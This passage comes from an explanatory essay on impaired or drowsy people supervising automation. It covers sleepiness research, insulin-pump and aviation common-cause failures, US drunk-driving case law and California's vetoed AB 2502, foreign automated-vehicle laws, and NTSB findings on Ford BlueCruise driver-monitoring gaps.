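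### When watching makes people sleepy

The drowsiness message is also based on the assumption that a tired person will stay focused more easily with less to do. Futurism's coverage of the prompts cites Charlie Klauer of Virginia Tech, who warns that taking tasks away from tired people can backfire. MobileSyrup notes that aviation researchers describe an "out-of-loop" problem, in which pilots who have long relied on automation become complacent and fail to monitor it properly.

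In *Effects of partially automated driving on the development of driver sleepiness* (2021), Ahlström and colleagues compared driving by hand with Level 2 driving on a Swedish motorway. They tested 89 drivers, by day after a full night's sleep and at night after too little. Drivers who used the automation rated themselves slightly sleepier. They also blinked for longer, had slower heart rates and showed more of the brain rhythms associated with drowsiness.

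Most of the sleepiness came from the night drives, however. By day, when the drivers were rested, the automation made little or no difference. This suggests supervising mostly brings out tiredness that is already there, which fits the results of *Supervision of a self-driving vehicle unmasks latent sleepiness*. The usual claim that automation puts drivers to sleep is therefore too broad. A rested person on a daytime trip may be bored without being impaired, and will probably recover when something happens. A person who is short of sleep can fall asleep when bored, and then needs minutes to recover after waking.

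Tiredness therefore gives drivers a reason to switch the system on, and having little to do then makes them more tired. Tesla's claim that FSD reduces fatigue may still be true of the fatigue that comes from having too much to do, such as steering for hours in heavy traffic, but the Swedish drivers had too little to do.

A count of supervisors who were impaired at the start of a trip will also be too low, because some become sleepy on the way. In the example above, 196 of the 214 automated trips began with a sober supervisor. If 3 per cent of those supervisors became dangerously sleepy during the trip, the number of impaired trips would rise from 18 to about 24, or from 8.4 to about 11 per cent of the total. A person who approves an AI agent's actions all day may tire in a similar way.

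### When the fault impairs the overseer

An automated insulin pump can make its overseer unfit to supervise it, even if they are sober and rested. A person with type 1 diabetes wears a sensor that estimates their blood sugar and a pump that delivers insulin, which lowers blood sugar. Software uses the sensor's readings to adjust the dose. The wearer is supposed to notice when something is wrong, check their blood sugar with a finger-prick test, stop the pump and eat sugar.

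If the sensor reads too high, the pump delivers insulin the wearer doesn't need, and their blood sugar falls. Below about 70 milligrams per decilitre, many people start to sweat or shake, which warns them that their blood sugar is low. Below about 54, the brain may not get enough glucose to work normally, and the wearer can become confused. If the level keeps falling, they may need another person to treat them. Some people who have had diabetes for many years lose the early symptoms, so they may become confused without warning.

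The overdose therefore makes the wearer slower to notice, understand, decide and act as the time to respond runs out. The wearer loses the chance to respond well before the physical harm, once they can no longer work out what to do.

It also means that the machine and its human backup do not fail independently, though designers may assume they do. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a pump seriously overdoses its user on 1 day in 1,000 and that the user is unfit to respond 1 per cent of the time. If the two were independent, they would coincide on 1 day in 100,000. If the overdose itself leaves the user unfit in half of all cases, they coincide on 1 day in 2,000, 50 times as often. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, because a single event defeats both the machine and its backup.

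Testing the wearer beforehand would not help, because they were fit until the pump went wrong. Many pumps can suspend insulin when they predict low blood sugar, but this safeguard also fails if the prediction relies on the faulty sensor. A fixed dose cap depends on neither the sensor nor the wearer's state of mind.

Helios Airways Flight 522 is a well-known case of the same kind from aviation. In 2005, its crew took off without noticing that the cabin pressure system was in manual mode after maintenance, and the cabin failed to pressurise as the aircraft climbed. A warning horn sounded, but the pilots misread it because the same horn also warned of problems with the take-off configuration. Lack of oxygen impaired them while they were still trying to find the fault, and they lost consciousness. The aircraft ran out of fuel and crashed near Athens, killing all 121 people on board.

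## When the law treats an impaired supervisor as the driver

Someone who drinks, gets into a car and switches on the automation has made a series of choices, unlike the Helios pilots, who did not choose to lose oxygen. Legislatures passed drunk-driving laws to punish choices like these, but they had in mind a drunk person who steers. When a machine steers, a court has to decide whether the person who should have been watching it was driving, and the answer depends a good deal on the verb in the statute.

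### Three legal tests

American states use three overlapping tests, two of which are driving and operating. Driving, in its narrow sense, means controlling a vehicle's speed and direction while it moves. Operating also includes using any control needed to set the vehicle in motion, so a person who starts the engine of a parked car operates it without driving it. Both definitions come from a Wisconsin statute, which Chief Justice Lucas (1991) quoted in a survey of the states' laws in *Mercer v. Department of Motor Vehicles*.

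Actual physical control is usually the broadest test, because a person can meet it just by being able to operate the vehicle. Florida's standard jury instruction requires that the person be in or on the vehicle and have "the capability to operate" it, whether or not they are operating it at the time.

A drunk person who sits behind the wheel of a parked car with the key in hand may therefore be in actual physical control of it. If they start the engine to run the heater, they are operating the car, and if they let it creep forward a metre, they are driving it. Only the last of these is drunk driving in California, because the state's statute forbids a drunk person "to drive a vehicle".

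In 1991, California was one of seven states whose impaired-driving statutes referred only to "driving", and courts in three of the other six interpreted the word broadly. The remaining 43 states used broader terms. Some of these laws may have changed in the 35 years since, so the count shows the general pattern but may not reflect any one state's current rule.

### Asleep in a parked car

The *Mercer* case began when neighbours called the police about a man slumped over the steering wheel of a legally parked car, with the engine running, the lights on and the seat belt fastened. An officer rocked the car and banged on it with a flashlight until the man, Barrie Mercer, woke and began pulling at the gears. He smelled strongly of alcohol but refused a test, telling the officer "I wasn't driving." The Department of Motor Vehicles revoked his licence for three years.

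The Supreme Court of California sided with Mercer. Lucas held that driving requires "volitional movement", meaning that the person must deliberately make the vehicle move. The officer had seen no movement, and police generally had to witness a minor offence to arrest someone for it without a warrant, so the arrest for drunk driving was unlawful. The revocation was invalid because it depended on a lawful arrest. The officer could have arrested Mercer for attempted drunk driving or for being drunk in public.

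The ruling doesn't protect everyone police find asleep in a stationary car, because prosecutors can use circumstantial evidence to prove that the car moved. In an earlier case, *People v. Wilson*, a court found enough evidence of driving when the defendant was alone in a car stopped on a freeway, more than a mile from the on-ramp, with the engine running. The Supreme Court of California later loosened a related rule, holding in *Troppman v. Valverde* that the law on consent to alcohol testing does not require proof that the person was driving immediately before the arrest.

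Mercer would probably have lost in most other states. Lucas found that most courts there treated a person asleep over the wheel with the engine running as operating the car or in actual physical control of it. New Jersey was an exception because its courts wanted evidence that the person intended to move the car.

A broad test lets police stop a drunk person before the car moves, whereas a narrow one gives drunk drivers a reason to pull over and sleep. Lucas acknowledged both benefits and left the choice to the legislature.

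An automated car can create the same problem. If the car detects that its drunk driver is unresponsive and stops in a traffic lane, its position is good evidence that somebody drove it there. If it parks legally instead, police may find the same scene as the officer in *Mercer*, although the car's logs could show when it moved and who switched the system on.

### Sharing the controls

A second line of cases deals with people who operate only some of a moving car's controls. In *In re Queen T* (Sonenshine, 1993), a drunk teenager steered from the passenger seat while a friend worked the pedals, because the friend didn't know the way. The court held that steering alone was driving. Two people can therefore drive one car at the same time, which undermines the argument that a drunk supervisor can't be driving because the machine is driving.

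In *People v. F.H.*, the passenger had no such agreement with the driver, her boyfriend. She grabbed the steering wheel during an argument with him, and the car rolled into a ditch. About three hours later, her blood alcohol concentration was 0.10. Presiding Justice Marchiano (2011) held that by seizing the wheel she had displaced him and become the driver herself.

No California court had decided the point, so Marchiano relied on four decisions from other states. A Washington court found it irrelevant that the passenger had touched the wheel for only a moment. A dissenting judge in Michigan thought a passenger who grabs the wheel merely hinders the driver, since the passenger can't work the headlights or turn signals. The majority replied that control need not be complete or exclusive.

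These cases concern people who acted. F.H. became a driver because she turned the wheel, and nothing in the decision suggests that she was driving while she merely sat within reach of it. A sleeping supervisor is not acting, so a prosecutor has to rely on an earlier act, such as switching the system on.

*State v. Packin* (Labrecque, 1969), a New Jersey speeding case, comes closest to that situation. Milton Packin was driving at 69 miles an hour in a 50 zone and blamed the cruise control, which he had set to 50 after a repair that morning. He argued that the device was driving instead of him. The court held that a motorist who hands control to an automatic device is still driving, and cannot escape a legal duty by "delegating a task he normally would perform to a mechanical device".

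The case is narrower than that sentence, which lawyers often quote as if it settled the matter for self-driving cars. Packin was sober, and the speeding offence did not depend on intent. Labrecque also distinguished a Minnesota case in which a driver's brakes had failed without warning, because Packin "had but to touch the brake" to switch the device off. The reasoning fits a Level 2 car, whose driver can override the system and has a duty to do so, much better than it fits a car with no brake pedal.

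No appellate court appears to have ruled on a drunk person using supervised automation. Trial courts have convicted such people, including the driver on the Bay Bridge, but a conviction at trial doesn't bind other courts. The precedents still favour the prosecution, because the driver of a Level 2 car usually gets in, sets off and switches the system on, all deliberate acts that make the car move or keep it moving.

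The defendant may also have trouble proving that the automation was on. Fortune (2018) reported that Tesla had not confirmed the Bay Bridge driver's claim about Autopilot.

### California's AB 2502

Assembly member Pellerin introduced AB 2502 on 20 February 2026 to remove any doubt on this point. The Los Angeles County District Attorney's Office described the gap in the law in a letter that the California Senate Committee on Public Safety reproduced. California's vehicle code defines a "driver" as someone who drives or is in actual physical control of a vehicle. But the drunk-driving statute uses the verb "drive", which the code does not define, so judges have had to decide what it means case by case.

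Pellerin also argued that companies' misleading advertising had led people to think they could use a partly automated car while drunk. A clear statute might correct that belief even if it changed no verdicts.

For drunk driving and related crimes, including vehicular manslaughter while intoxicated, the first text would define "drive" to include the volitional movement of a vehicle at Levels 0 to 3 of the SAE scale. Motoring clubs supported including Level 3 because a drunk person can't safely respond to a takeover request within seconds. The simulator results of Wiedemann and colleagues at a blood alcohol concentration of 0.08 support this reasoning.

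In March, an analyst for the Assembly Committee on Public Safety raised two doubts about the bill. It might have little effect, because any volitional movement of a vehicle already counted as driving, whatever the level of automation. And because its list stopped at Level 3, it might imply that nobody could count as the driver of a Level 4 or 5 car. The analyst gave the example of a drunk passenger who moves from the back of such a car to the driver's seat and starts steering. That person is probably driving under existing law, but the bill could have given them a defence.

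In July the Senate removed the SAE levels from the bill and instead applied it to "driver support features" that require a person to supervise, including those that require the person to take over on request. An August amendment excluded features that need no supervision and will never prompt anyone to take control.

The new wording created two problems. SAE International calls features up to Level 2 "driver support" and those from Level 3 upwards "automated driving". The bill used "driver support" without defining it and extended it to cars whose features engineers would call automated driving. The exclusion was also incomplete. SAE's standard allows a Level 4 car to offer its user the controls, as long as the car can bring itself to safety if the user ignores the offer. Such a car falls outside the bill's definition of driving because it does not require anyone to take over, but it also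 falls outside the exclusion because it may make a request.

According to the legislative record of AB 2502, no organisation submitted an argument against the bill, and no member of either house voted against it. Supporters included Mothers Against Drunk Driving and many police associations. The Assembly approved the final text on 26 August by 79 votes to 0.

Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on 27 September 2026. He wrote that he shared Pellerin's goal, but that the bill would introduce "significant uncertainties into DUI law" (driving under the influence). He argued that because the bill did not define "driver support features", police and courts might have to settle complex questions about a car's software before deciding whether a drunk person had been driving. He also noted that the Bay Bridge driver had been convicted under existing law, and asked the legislature to return in 2027 with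 a broader framework covering different vehicle technologies and traffic offences.

Two days before the veto, Newsom signed four bills against drunk driving (Lewis and Hepler, 2026, *Gov. Newsom signs 4 new California DUI laws; advocates want more*), so the veto was not a sign of leniency towards drunk drivers. Among other things, the new laws make it easier to charge repeat offenders with a felony, or with murder if they kill someone.

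Newsom's objection to the wording is good, mainly because of the exclusion. A prosecutor now has to prove that the defendant made the car move. Under the bill, a defendant could have argued that the car was in a mode that needed no supervision, and the prosecutor might have needed an engineer to rebut that. The original list of levels would have been less open to this defence because it used a published standard and covered nearly every car a private buyer could own.

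The argument from the Bay Bridge conviction is weaker, because one conviction shows that a court can apply the old law to a car on Autopilot but does little to inform people who think the automation makes it legal to be impaired behind the wheel. Still, the veto may have made little practical difference. The Assembly's appropriations committee had found it unclear whether the bill would send more people to jail, because police probably enforce the existing law whether or not a car is partly automated.

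### Widen and Wolf on cars for drunk passengers

AB 2502 dealt with cars that need a fit person. The law professor William Widen and the computer engineer Marilyn Wolf considered the opposite case, a car that somebody buys to get home when drunk. They argue that such a car must do more than drive itself well.

The argument starts from the premise that merely being able to control a car can create liability. The parked-car cases support this in states that use the "actual physical control" standard, because courts there have convicted people who were asleep and so not controlling the car. The premise is doubtful in California, because *Mercer* requires the car to move.

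They then point out that a car can drive itself and still leave its occupant with the capability to operate it. A Level 4 car may have a steering wheel, pedals and a button that returns it to manual driving. If it does, a drunk occupant could take over the driving, whatever the car's SAE level. A jury that applied Florida's instruction literally could find that a passenger in the driver's seat had the capability to operate the car.

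A car meant for drunk people therefore has to take away their capability to operate it, at least for the length of the trip. The manufacturer could leave out the wheel and pedals or lock them until the car has parked. Widen and Wolf treat this as a design requirement that lawyers and engineers should settle together before the car goes on sale.

The last part of the argument is that hardware is not enough and statutes must protect both the occupant and the owner. Florida already treats an engaged automated driving system as the vehicle's operator, "unless the context otherwise requires". This may not protect a drunk occupant, because a prosecutor could argue that drunk driving is a context that requires otherwise, or that someone can be in actual physical control without being the operator. Owners could also face civil claims. Florida's courts have long held owners responsible for the negligence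 of people to whom they lend their cars, so a drunk owner whose car hit a cyclist on the way home might avoid jail but still have to pay damages.

The worry behind the parked-car cases also applies to a Level 4 car, because a drunk passenger may wake up, dislike the route and take the wheel. That is a reason to lock the controls, even in a state where the passenger faces no charge for being near them. The cases themselves arguably don't carry over, because courts punish the drunk person asleep in a parked car on the grounds that nobody else is going to drive it, and a Level 4 car is already driving itself.

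In California, if driving means deliberately causing a vehicle to move, pressing "go" on an automated car's screen might count as driving, and a locked steering wheel would be no defence. That test would also cover anyone who gives a taxi driver an address, which is absurd. A court could avoid this result by also requiring physical control, as California's jury instruction does, but no California decision has yet done so for automated cars.

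Locking the controls can also make the car less safe. If the car stalls on a level crossing, a passenger with working controls might get it off the tracks. The lock would also stop a sober friend in the front seat from taking over, unless the car could tell the friend from the owner. A breath test could unlock the controls for a sober person, and Congress has ordered regulators to require impairment detection in new cars. But an unreliable test would let some impaired people take control.

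Widen and Wolf are right that both a legal rule and a lock on the controls are needed. A statute declaring every Level 4 occupant a passenger would solve the legal problem but still leave a drunk person able to take the wheel. A lock would prevent that, but a cautious customer would still want to know that a jury would consider them a passenger.

### Britain, Germany and Australia

Other countries have defined the person's role first, then decided how fit that person must be. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 creates a "user-in-charge", a person in position to control the car while an authorised system drives it. The user-in-charge is immune from offences that arise from how the car drives, such as speeding, but not from offences that arise from their own condition. They must still be qualified and fit to drive, because the car may issue a "transition demand" for them to take control.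 The immunity ends once the time allowed for responding has run out.

The Act provides separately for journeys with no user-in-charge. A licensed company oversees these journeys, and the people on board are passengers, who may be drunk just as they may in a taxi.

British law also has an older offence, similar to actual physical control, of being "in charge" of a car while over the alcohol limit. A defendant can escape conviction by proving there was no likelihood of their driving while still over the limit. American states with a broad test could copy this defence. It would protect someone who sleeps in the car after handing the key to a friend, and perhaps the owner of a car with locked controls.

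In Germany, a person who switches on a Level 3 function is legally the driver, even while the car drives itself. The 2017 amendment to the Road Traffic Act lets that driver turn their attention away from the traffic but requires them to stay alert enough to take over without delay, either on request or when the system obviously can no longer handle the situation. The ordinary alcohol rules therefore apply. A 2021 amendment allows Level 4 vehicles in approved areas under a "technical supervisor", a person who can remotely shut the vehicle down or approve a manoeuvre. The passengers have no driving role, so the remote supervisor is the person who needs to be fit.

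Australia's National Transport Commission has proposed a national law that would require a "fallback-ready user", a term SAE International also uses, to hold a licence, stay sober and remain ready to respond. A passenger in a car that handles its own failures would have none of these duties.

| | Who must be fit to drive | Who may be drunk | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great Britain | The user-in-charge | Passengers on a journey with no user-in-charge | Passed in 2024; government plans full implementation in the second half of 2027 |
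| Germany | Anyone using a Level 3 function | Passengers in an approved Level 4 vehicle | In force since 2017 (Level 3) and 2021 (Level 4) |
| Australia | The fallback-ready user | Passengers in a car that needs no fallback from them | Proposal |
| California | Anyone who deliberately moves the car | Probably passengers who touch no controls | Case law; AB 2502 vetoed |

The three national schemes all require a Level 3 user to be sober, as AB 2502 would have. They differ from the broad American test on Level 4, because they depend on whether the person may have to take over, while the American test of "actual physical control" depends on whether the person could interfere with the system. The national schemes' approach seems better for deciding who may ride home drunk, but it gives no guidance on what to do about a passenger who interferes anyway.

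### Hard cases

A drunk owner who lies down in the back seat of a Level 2 car and tells it to go home is plainly driving drunk, and leaving the driver's seat makes it worse. In a Level 4 car, the California Senate Committee on Public Safety thought that volitional movement would be "very difficult to establish" if the person never touched the wheel, the pedals or "any other control that moves the vehicle". It is still unclear whether a touchscreen counts as such a control.

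When nobody is in the driver's seat, California's rules on autonomous vehicles define the "operator" as the person who causes the technology to engage. This does not hurt a drunk owner in California, where the crime is driving, but in a state that punishes drunk operating, a similar definition could make the owner an offender while riding in the back seat. A prosecutor could use the definition this way even though the legislature would have written it to decide who is responsible for a car with no driver.

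In a state that uses actual physical control, a drunk owner may count as the driver just by sitting in the front seat of a Level 4 car with a working steering wheel. In California the owner is probably a passenger until they take hold of the wheel, at which point they become a driver, as F.H. did. This applies even if they grab the wheel to avoid a lorry that the car seems not to have detected. The owner might plead necessity, but a drunk person's impression that the car had not detected the lorry is poor evidence.

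An emergency stop button is an easier case, because pressing it probably does not count as operating or driving the vehicle. Under the Wisconsin definition, operating means using a control needed to put the vehicle in motion, and a stop button halts it. Pressing the button is not driving in the usual sense either, because it affects speed but gives no control over direction. A prosecutor could still cite the Michigan majority's view that control need not be complete. A train passenger who pulls the emergency brake is the sensible comparison, and that passenger would not be considered the driver. Legislatures should settle the question with a one-line statute, because a passenger who fears arrest may not press the button when there is a fire.

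A drunk Level 3 user is guilty of the ordinary drunk-driving offence even if the car completes the trip without incident and never issues a takeover request. They deliberately set the car going, and the offence does not require a crash. They may look more sympathetic than a user who does receive a request, but they are like a drunk driver who gets home by luck, because they could not know when they set off that no takeover would be needed.

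If the car injures someone without ever having made a takeover request, the user may not be guilty of California's more serious offence of drunk driving causing injury. That offence has four elements, which Marchiano set out in *F.H.*: intoxication, driving, a further unlawful act or neglect of a duty, and an injury that results from that act or neglect. A Level 3 user has no duty to watch the road, so they may have neglected nothing. *Packin* suggests that a court could blame them for the car's own traffic violation, but Packin, unlike a Level 3 user, had a duty to watch his speed. The user could therefore be convicted only of drunk driving, which may be correct if a sober user would have done nothing differently.

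Most forms of impairment fall outside drunk-driving laws. The young man who was asleep when his Tesla hit a patrol car near Fairfield was not drunk, so he would not be a drunk driver even if the law counted supervising the car as driving it. Prosecutors have to use general offences such as reckless driving in these cases. New Jersey goes further than most states by letting a jury infer recklessness in a fatal crash if the driver fell asleep or had been awake for more than 24 hours. Legislatures have found it easier to write rules about alcohol because police can measure it with a breath test, and they have no comparable roadside test for lost sleep.

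### What punishment can achieve

The threat of punishment deters people only if they consider it when deciding what to do. That is hard for a drunk person leaving a bar, who is thinking about getting home and may misjudge how drunk they are, as some of Pirooz and colleagues' volunteers did.

Automation may weaken the threat of arrest even for a person who calculates carefully. In a hypothetical example, a taxi costs $40, an arrest would cost the driver $10,000 in fines and lost wages, and the chance of arrest on the way home is 1 in 100. The expected cost of driving is $100, so the taxi is cheaper. But police often spot drunk drivers by their weaving. If automation holds the lane so well that the chance of arrest falls to 1 in 400, the expected cost drops to $25 and driving becomes cheaper than the taxi. The penalty would have to rise above $16,000 to make the taxi cheaper again.

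Legislatures tend to raise penalties, and the four laws that Newsom signed partly do this. Criminologists generally find that the likelihood of being caught deters people more than the severity of the sentence. A driver who thinks the automation makes the trip legal expects no punishment, so a higher penalty won't deter them. This is the best argument for a law like AB 2502, provided that people hear about the law.

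But the decision to drive home drunk often begins earlier, when a sober person drives to the bar without a plan for getting back. Someone who owns an automated car may plan to let the car drive them home. They make that plan while sober, when a clear rule can still change their mind. Deterrence may therefore work better against planned use of automation than against impulsive use.

Treating the supervisor as the driver can also backfire. If the penalty is the same with the automation on or off, a drunk person who is determined to drive has no legal reason to choose the safer option. A lighter penalty for using the automation would give them one, but it would also tempt people who would otherwise have taken a taxi. Which effect is larger depends on how many people are in each group, and nobody has measured that. Lucas faced a similar trade-off in *Mercer*, where the narrow rule rewarded drunk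 drivers for parking but made it harder to arrest those about to set off.

Punishment does more than deter. Suspending a licence can keep some repeat offenders off the road, and a conviction puts on record that the person, not the car, was to blame. But both come after the trip. Lawmakers can influence earlier decisions by regulating manufacturers, who are sober when they choose how to advertise the system and the conditions under which it will start.

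## What driver monitoring sees and misses

Manufacturers also choose how closely a car checks on the person supervising it. Most use a driver monitoring system, a set of sensors that estimates where the driver is looking or what state they are in. They built most of these systems to catch distraction, and the systems are much less useful for judging whether the driver is fit to supervise.

### How monitoring works

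An older method measures torque, the twisting force of the driver's hands on the steering wheel. The car warns the driver if it detects no force for a set time. Torque shows that something is pulling on the wheel, but not whether the driver is watching the road, and many drivers barely touch the wheel. In 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot crashed near Williston, Florida, in the first fatal US crash involving partial automation. Autopilot was on for 37 minutes of the trip and detected torque for a total of 25 seconds, according to *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents.

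Newer systems film the driver's face, usually with an infrared camera that also works at night. Software finds the eyes and other features, works out which way the head is turned, and estimates the line of sight from the position of the pupils. It then checks which zone that line passes through, such as the windscreen, the instruments or the central screen.

In the Ford Mustang Mach-E that the NTSB examined, the system's estimate of where the driver was looking could be wrong by up to 4.1 degrees. At the windscreen, that is an error of less than three inches, so the system can tell whether a driver is looking at the road or the central screen. Fifty metres down the road, the error is about 3.6 metres, the width of a traffic lane, so the system can't tell whether the driver is looking at a stopped car or at the empty lane beside it.

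The same images can show how far the eyelids have closed. A common measure of drowsiness, called PERCLOS, is the share of time that the eyelids cover at least 80 per cent of the pupils. Eyelids also drop when people look down, so reading a screen can make a driver appear drowsy in the images.

A timer turns these estimates into warnings. The Mach-E had BlueCruise, a Level 2 system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain mapped highways. If the driver looks away from the road for five straight seconds, the car shows a message and sounds a chime. If the driver is looking at the instruments, the chime comes three seconds after the message. If the driver still doesn't look up, the car adds a continuous sound and a vibration, and finally brakes to about 6 miles an hour or to a stop. Looking at the road for at least 0.2 seconds resets the timer.

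Ford designed this camera system to detect distraction only. A separate feature checked for drowsiness by detecting irregular steering, so it could work only while the driver was steering. The car therefore had no check for tiredness while BlueCruise was on.

### Eyes, mind and fitness

A camera can measure fairly directly where a driver is looking. It is harder to tell whether the driver is thinking about the road, because a daydreaming driver also looks straight ahead. Even an attentive driver may be unfit to drive. A drunk driver, for example, may be looking at the road and thinking about it but still react too slowly.

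People can look at a hazard without responding to it. In a 2018 test-track study that the NTSB cites, Victor and colleagues had drivers supervise a car that steered very reliably until it met an obstacle. Reminders kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but 21 of the 76 hit the obstacle while looking at it. Some had expected the car to deal with it.

Hazards are also easy to miss when they are rare. The NTSB describes a laboratory study in which people watched brief clips of road scenes. When only 1 per cent of the scenes contained a hazard, participants missed sudden, obvious hazards 57 per cent of the time. Someone supervising a car that rarely makes mistakes is in a similar position.

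Dong and colleagues found that people who have been drinking look at fewer points, and look at each for longer. Alcohol may therefore make a driver look more attentive, and a system that checks only whether the eyes face forward could record that fixed stare as good supervision.

### The Philadelphia crash

Shortly after three in the morning on 3 March 2024, a Toyota Prius sat disabled in the left lane of Interstate 95 in Philadelphia. The driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. Both cars were in a long-term work zone, where the speed limit was 45 miles an hour instead of the usual 55. A 23-year-old woman was approaching in the same lane in a Mach-E at a steady 71 to 72 miles an hour, with BlueCruise in hands-free mode.

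A car ahead of her swerved around the stopped vehicles, lost control and hit the barriers. The Mach-E then struck the Elantra at 72.4 miles an hour. Neither she nor the car had braked or steered. The impact pushed the Elantra into the Prius, and both into a passing Toyota. The crash killed the Elantra's driver, who was getting out of his car, and the Prius's driver, who was standing beside the Elantra. The Mach-E's driver had minor injuries. She told police that she had been drinking and that the car was in "auto drive" mode.

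A hospital test about three and a half hours later found 0.126 grams of alcohol per decilitre of her blood serum. Serum contains more alcohol than whole blood, so the NTSB divided the figure by 1.2 to get about 0.105. It then added back the alcohol her body would have cleared since the crash, at 0.01 to 0.025 an hour, and estimated that her BAC at the time of the crash was 0.14 to 0.19, roughly twice the legal limit. The estimate assumes that she had already absorbed all the alcohol she had drunk. A blood test also found THC, the main psychoactive substance in cannabis, at a level that can persist in a frequent user after the drug's effects have worn off.

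The monitoring system's records give a different impression of her condition. She had been driving in hands-free mode for a minute when the system warned her for looking away from the road, 26 seconds before the crash. Three seconds later it recorded her eyes as back on the road. It logged her gaze as forward for the whole of the last five seconds and classed her as attentive, with high confidence.

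The camera also saved one picture, taken two seconds before impact. It shows her sitting upright with her eyes open and her left hand around a dark, rectangular object that resembles a phone. Her forearms appear to rest on the steering wheel, with the object at the top of the wheel.

Investigators put another driver in the same model of car, had him copy her posture and asked him to look at a phone held in that position. The system classed him as looking through the windscreen whether the phone was upright or sideways. The camera sits on the steering column and faces the driver, so it can't detect objects that block the driver's view between the top of the wheel and the windscreen. The reconstruction was inexact because the man was three inches taller than the woman. Her phone records show no call or text at the time of the crash, but they wouldn't show app use. NTSB concluded that the system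 "would have permitted" her to use a phone without an alert, and that she was probably using one.

The NTSB attributed her failure to respond mainly to impairment from alcohol, which cannabis may have made worse, and to distraction, probably by the phone. It traced the distraction to overreliance, which means using automation without properly monitoring it or in situations it was not designed for. It also blamed her speed, and Ford for letting BlueCruise run that fast in a work zone. The evidence can't show how much each factor mattered, and either alcohol or the phone alone might have been enough to make her hit the Elantra.

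Even a fit driver would have had little time at that speed. The curve and crest of the road allowed a view of the Elantra from at least 524 feet away, which is about five seconds at 71 miles an hour and 7.9 seconds at 45. The swerving car blocked part of that view, and nobody knows for how long, because the Mach-E saved only two seconds of sensor data from before the impact. NTSB found that the woman had "adequate opportunity" to begin avoiding the crash, but it assumed an attentive driver keeping to the speed limit, so the finding is less certain for an attentive driver at 72.

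### The San Antonio crash

Eight days earlier, another Mach-E in hands-free mode had hit a stationary Honda in the centre lane of Interstate 10 in San Antonio, killing the Honda's driver. The Ford's driver, a 44-year-old man, was following directions to a charging station. A police officer checked him for intoxication and found no signs of it, and NTSB ruled it out as a factor. The Honda's driver was drunk, with a BAC of 0.326, which may be why his car had stopped there.

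The road was straight and lit, and the Honda was in view for about 12 seconds. In the last five of those, the Ford's driver looked at the central screen for four seconds in total, in glances of 1.4, 1.6 and 1 seconds. After each one he looked at the road, for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds. Each glance at the road reset the timer, and the system classed him as attentive with medium to high confidence.

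The car had already warned him twice, 29 and 8 seconds before the crash, each time after he had looked away for at least five seconds. Altogether he looked away for at least 14 of roughly the last 35 seconds. (NTSB says the last 30, but the first of these long looks must have begun earlier, since the warning came at the end of it.)

With a five-second limit and a 0.2-second reset, a driver could in principle look away for 96 per cent of a trip without getting a warning. Ford could fix this by changing the timer, but that would have done little about the main problem in Philadelphia, where the system registered the driver as looking at the road.

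His saved picture also shows why eyelids are hard to interpret. In the picture, taken two seconds before impact, his left eye appears closed and his right eye partly open. According to the gaze record, he was looking at the central screen at that moment, so he had probably just lowered his eyes.

### NTSB's recommendations and Ford's reply

NTSB found that Ford's system did not effectively reduce distraction, and that the United States urgently needed performance standards for driver monitoring. In letters dated 14 April 2026, NTSB (2026) asked Ford to change the monitoring in its new vehicles so that it warns drivers about short looks away that add up over time, distinguishes looking at the road from looking at an object in front of it, and times its alerts to minimize how long drivers look away from the road. NTSB asked NHTSA to require the same of every new car with a Level 2 system.

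NTSB also recommended that Ford keep automatic emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is running, and restrict how far above the speed limit drivers can set the system. It wanted cars to record more data about their automation and to notify the manufacturer after a serious crash. Ford learned of the Philadelphia crash a month after it happened, when NTSB called.

All three changes to monitoring concern attention. Even if Ford made them perfectly, a driver with a BAC of 0.15 who put the phone away and watched the road could still use BlueCruise without a warning. NTSB addressed fitness separately, repeating an older recommendation that NHTSA require all new vehicles to have technology that detects alcohol impairment and can prevent or limit driving. NHTSA has missed Congress's 2024 deadline for such a rule.

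In a statement quoted by ArcaMax, Ford said that the investigation "found no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise" and called alcohol impairment "a key factor in these incidents". It also promised to consider the recommendations seriously. The remark about alcohol is misleading if it refers to the people supervising BlueCruise, since only one of the two was drunk. Shepardson reports more narrowly that the Mach-E's driver was impaired in one of the crashes. The absence of equipment failures is also a weak defence, because the NTSB was criticising monitoring that worked as Ford had designed it.

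NTSB asked for a formal response within 90 days, but Ford does not seem to have published one. According to CBT News, NHTSA had three investigations into BlueCruise pending at the time of the hearing.

In December 2026 Ford announced a second generation of its hands-free system for a pickup due next year, and drivers will still have to supervise it (Levin, *Ford's Next-Generation Hands-Free System Aims To Take On Tesla FSD*). Ford's customers have now driven a billion miles hands-free (Dnistran, *Ford’s BlueCruise Driving Assist System Hits 1 Billion Hands-Free Miles*). By the end of 2025, Ford had reported 35 Level 2 crashes to NHTSA, three of them fatal. Dividing the crashes by the miles would not give a reliable crash rate, because manufacturers don't hear about every crash.

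### European requirements and American ratings

Since July 2026, every new car sold in the EU has needed a system that tracks the driver's gaze and warns of distraction, whether the driver or the automation is steering. Separate EU rules require a drowsiness warning. The European New Car Assessment Programme (Euro NCAP), which publishes safety ratings, requires more for its top score. The NTSB compared Euro NCAP's October 2025 protocol with the system in the two Fords.

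| | 2022 Mach-E | Euro NCAP |
|---|---|---|
| Warning for one long look away | After 5 seconds | After 3 seconds |
| Warning for repeated short looks away | None | After a total of 10 seconds within 30 |
| Look at the road that resets the count | 0.2 seconds | 2 seconds |
| Phone held near the top of the wheel | Not detected | Must be detected |

The comparison is a little unfair to Ford, because the cars were older than the protocol, but it does show that the technology can do better. Under these rules, the driver in San Antonio would have received his warnings sooner, and probably more of them. It is less clear that he would have stopped looking at the screen, since he had already gone back to it after two chimes. The rules would also still let a driver spend more than half the trip looking away from the road, by repeatedly looking away for just under three seconds and then back for two.

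In the United States, the main ratings come from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by insurers. Its test of Level 2 safeguards, published in March 2024, measures how accurately a system tracks the driver's eyes and head. Testers also hold a phone-shaped object and try to fool the steering sensor by hanging a weight on the wheel. In the first round, IIHS rated 11 of 14 systems poor and none good. The ratings assess protection against inattention and misuse, so a good rating would not mean that a car could recognise a drunk driver.

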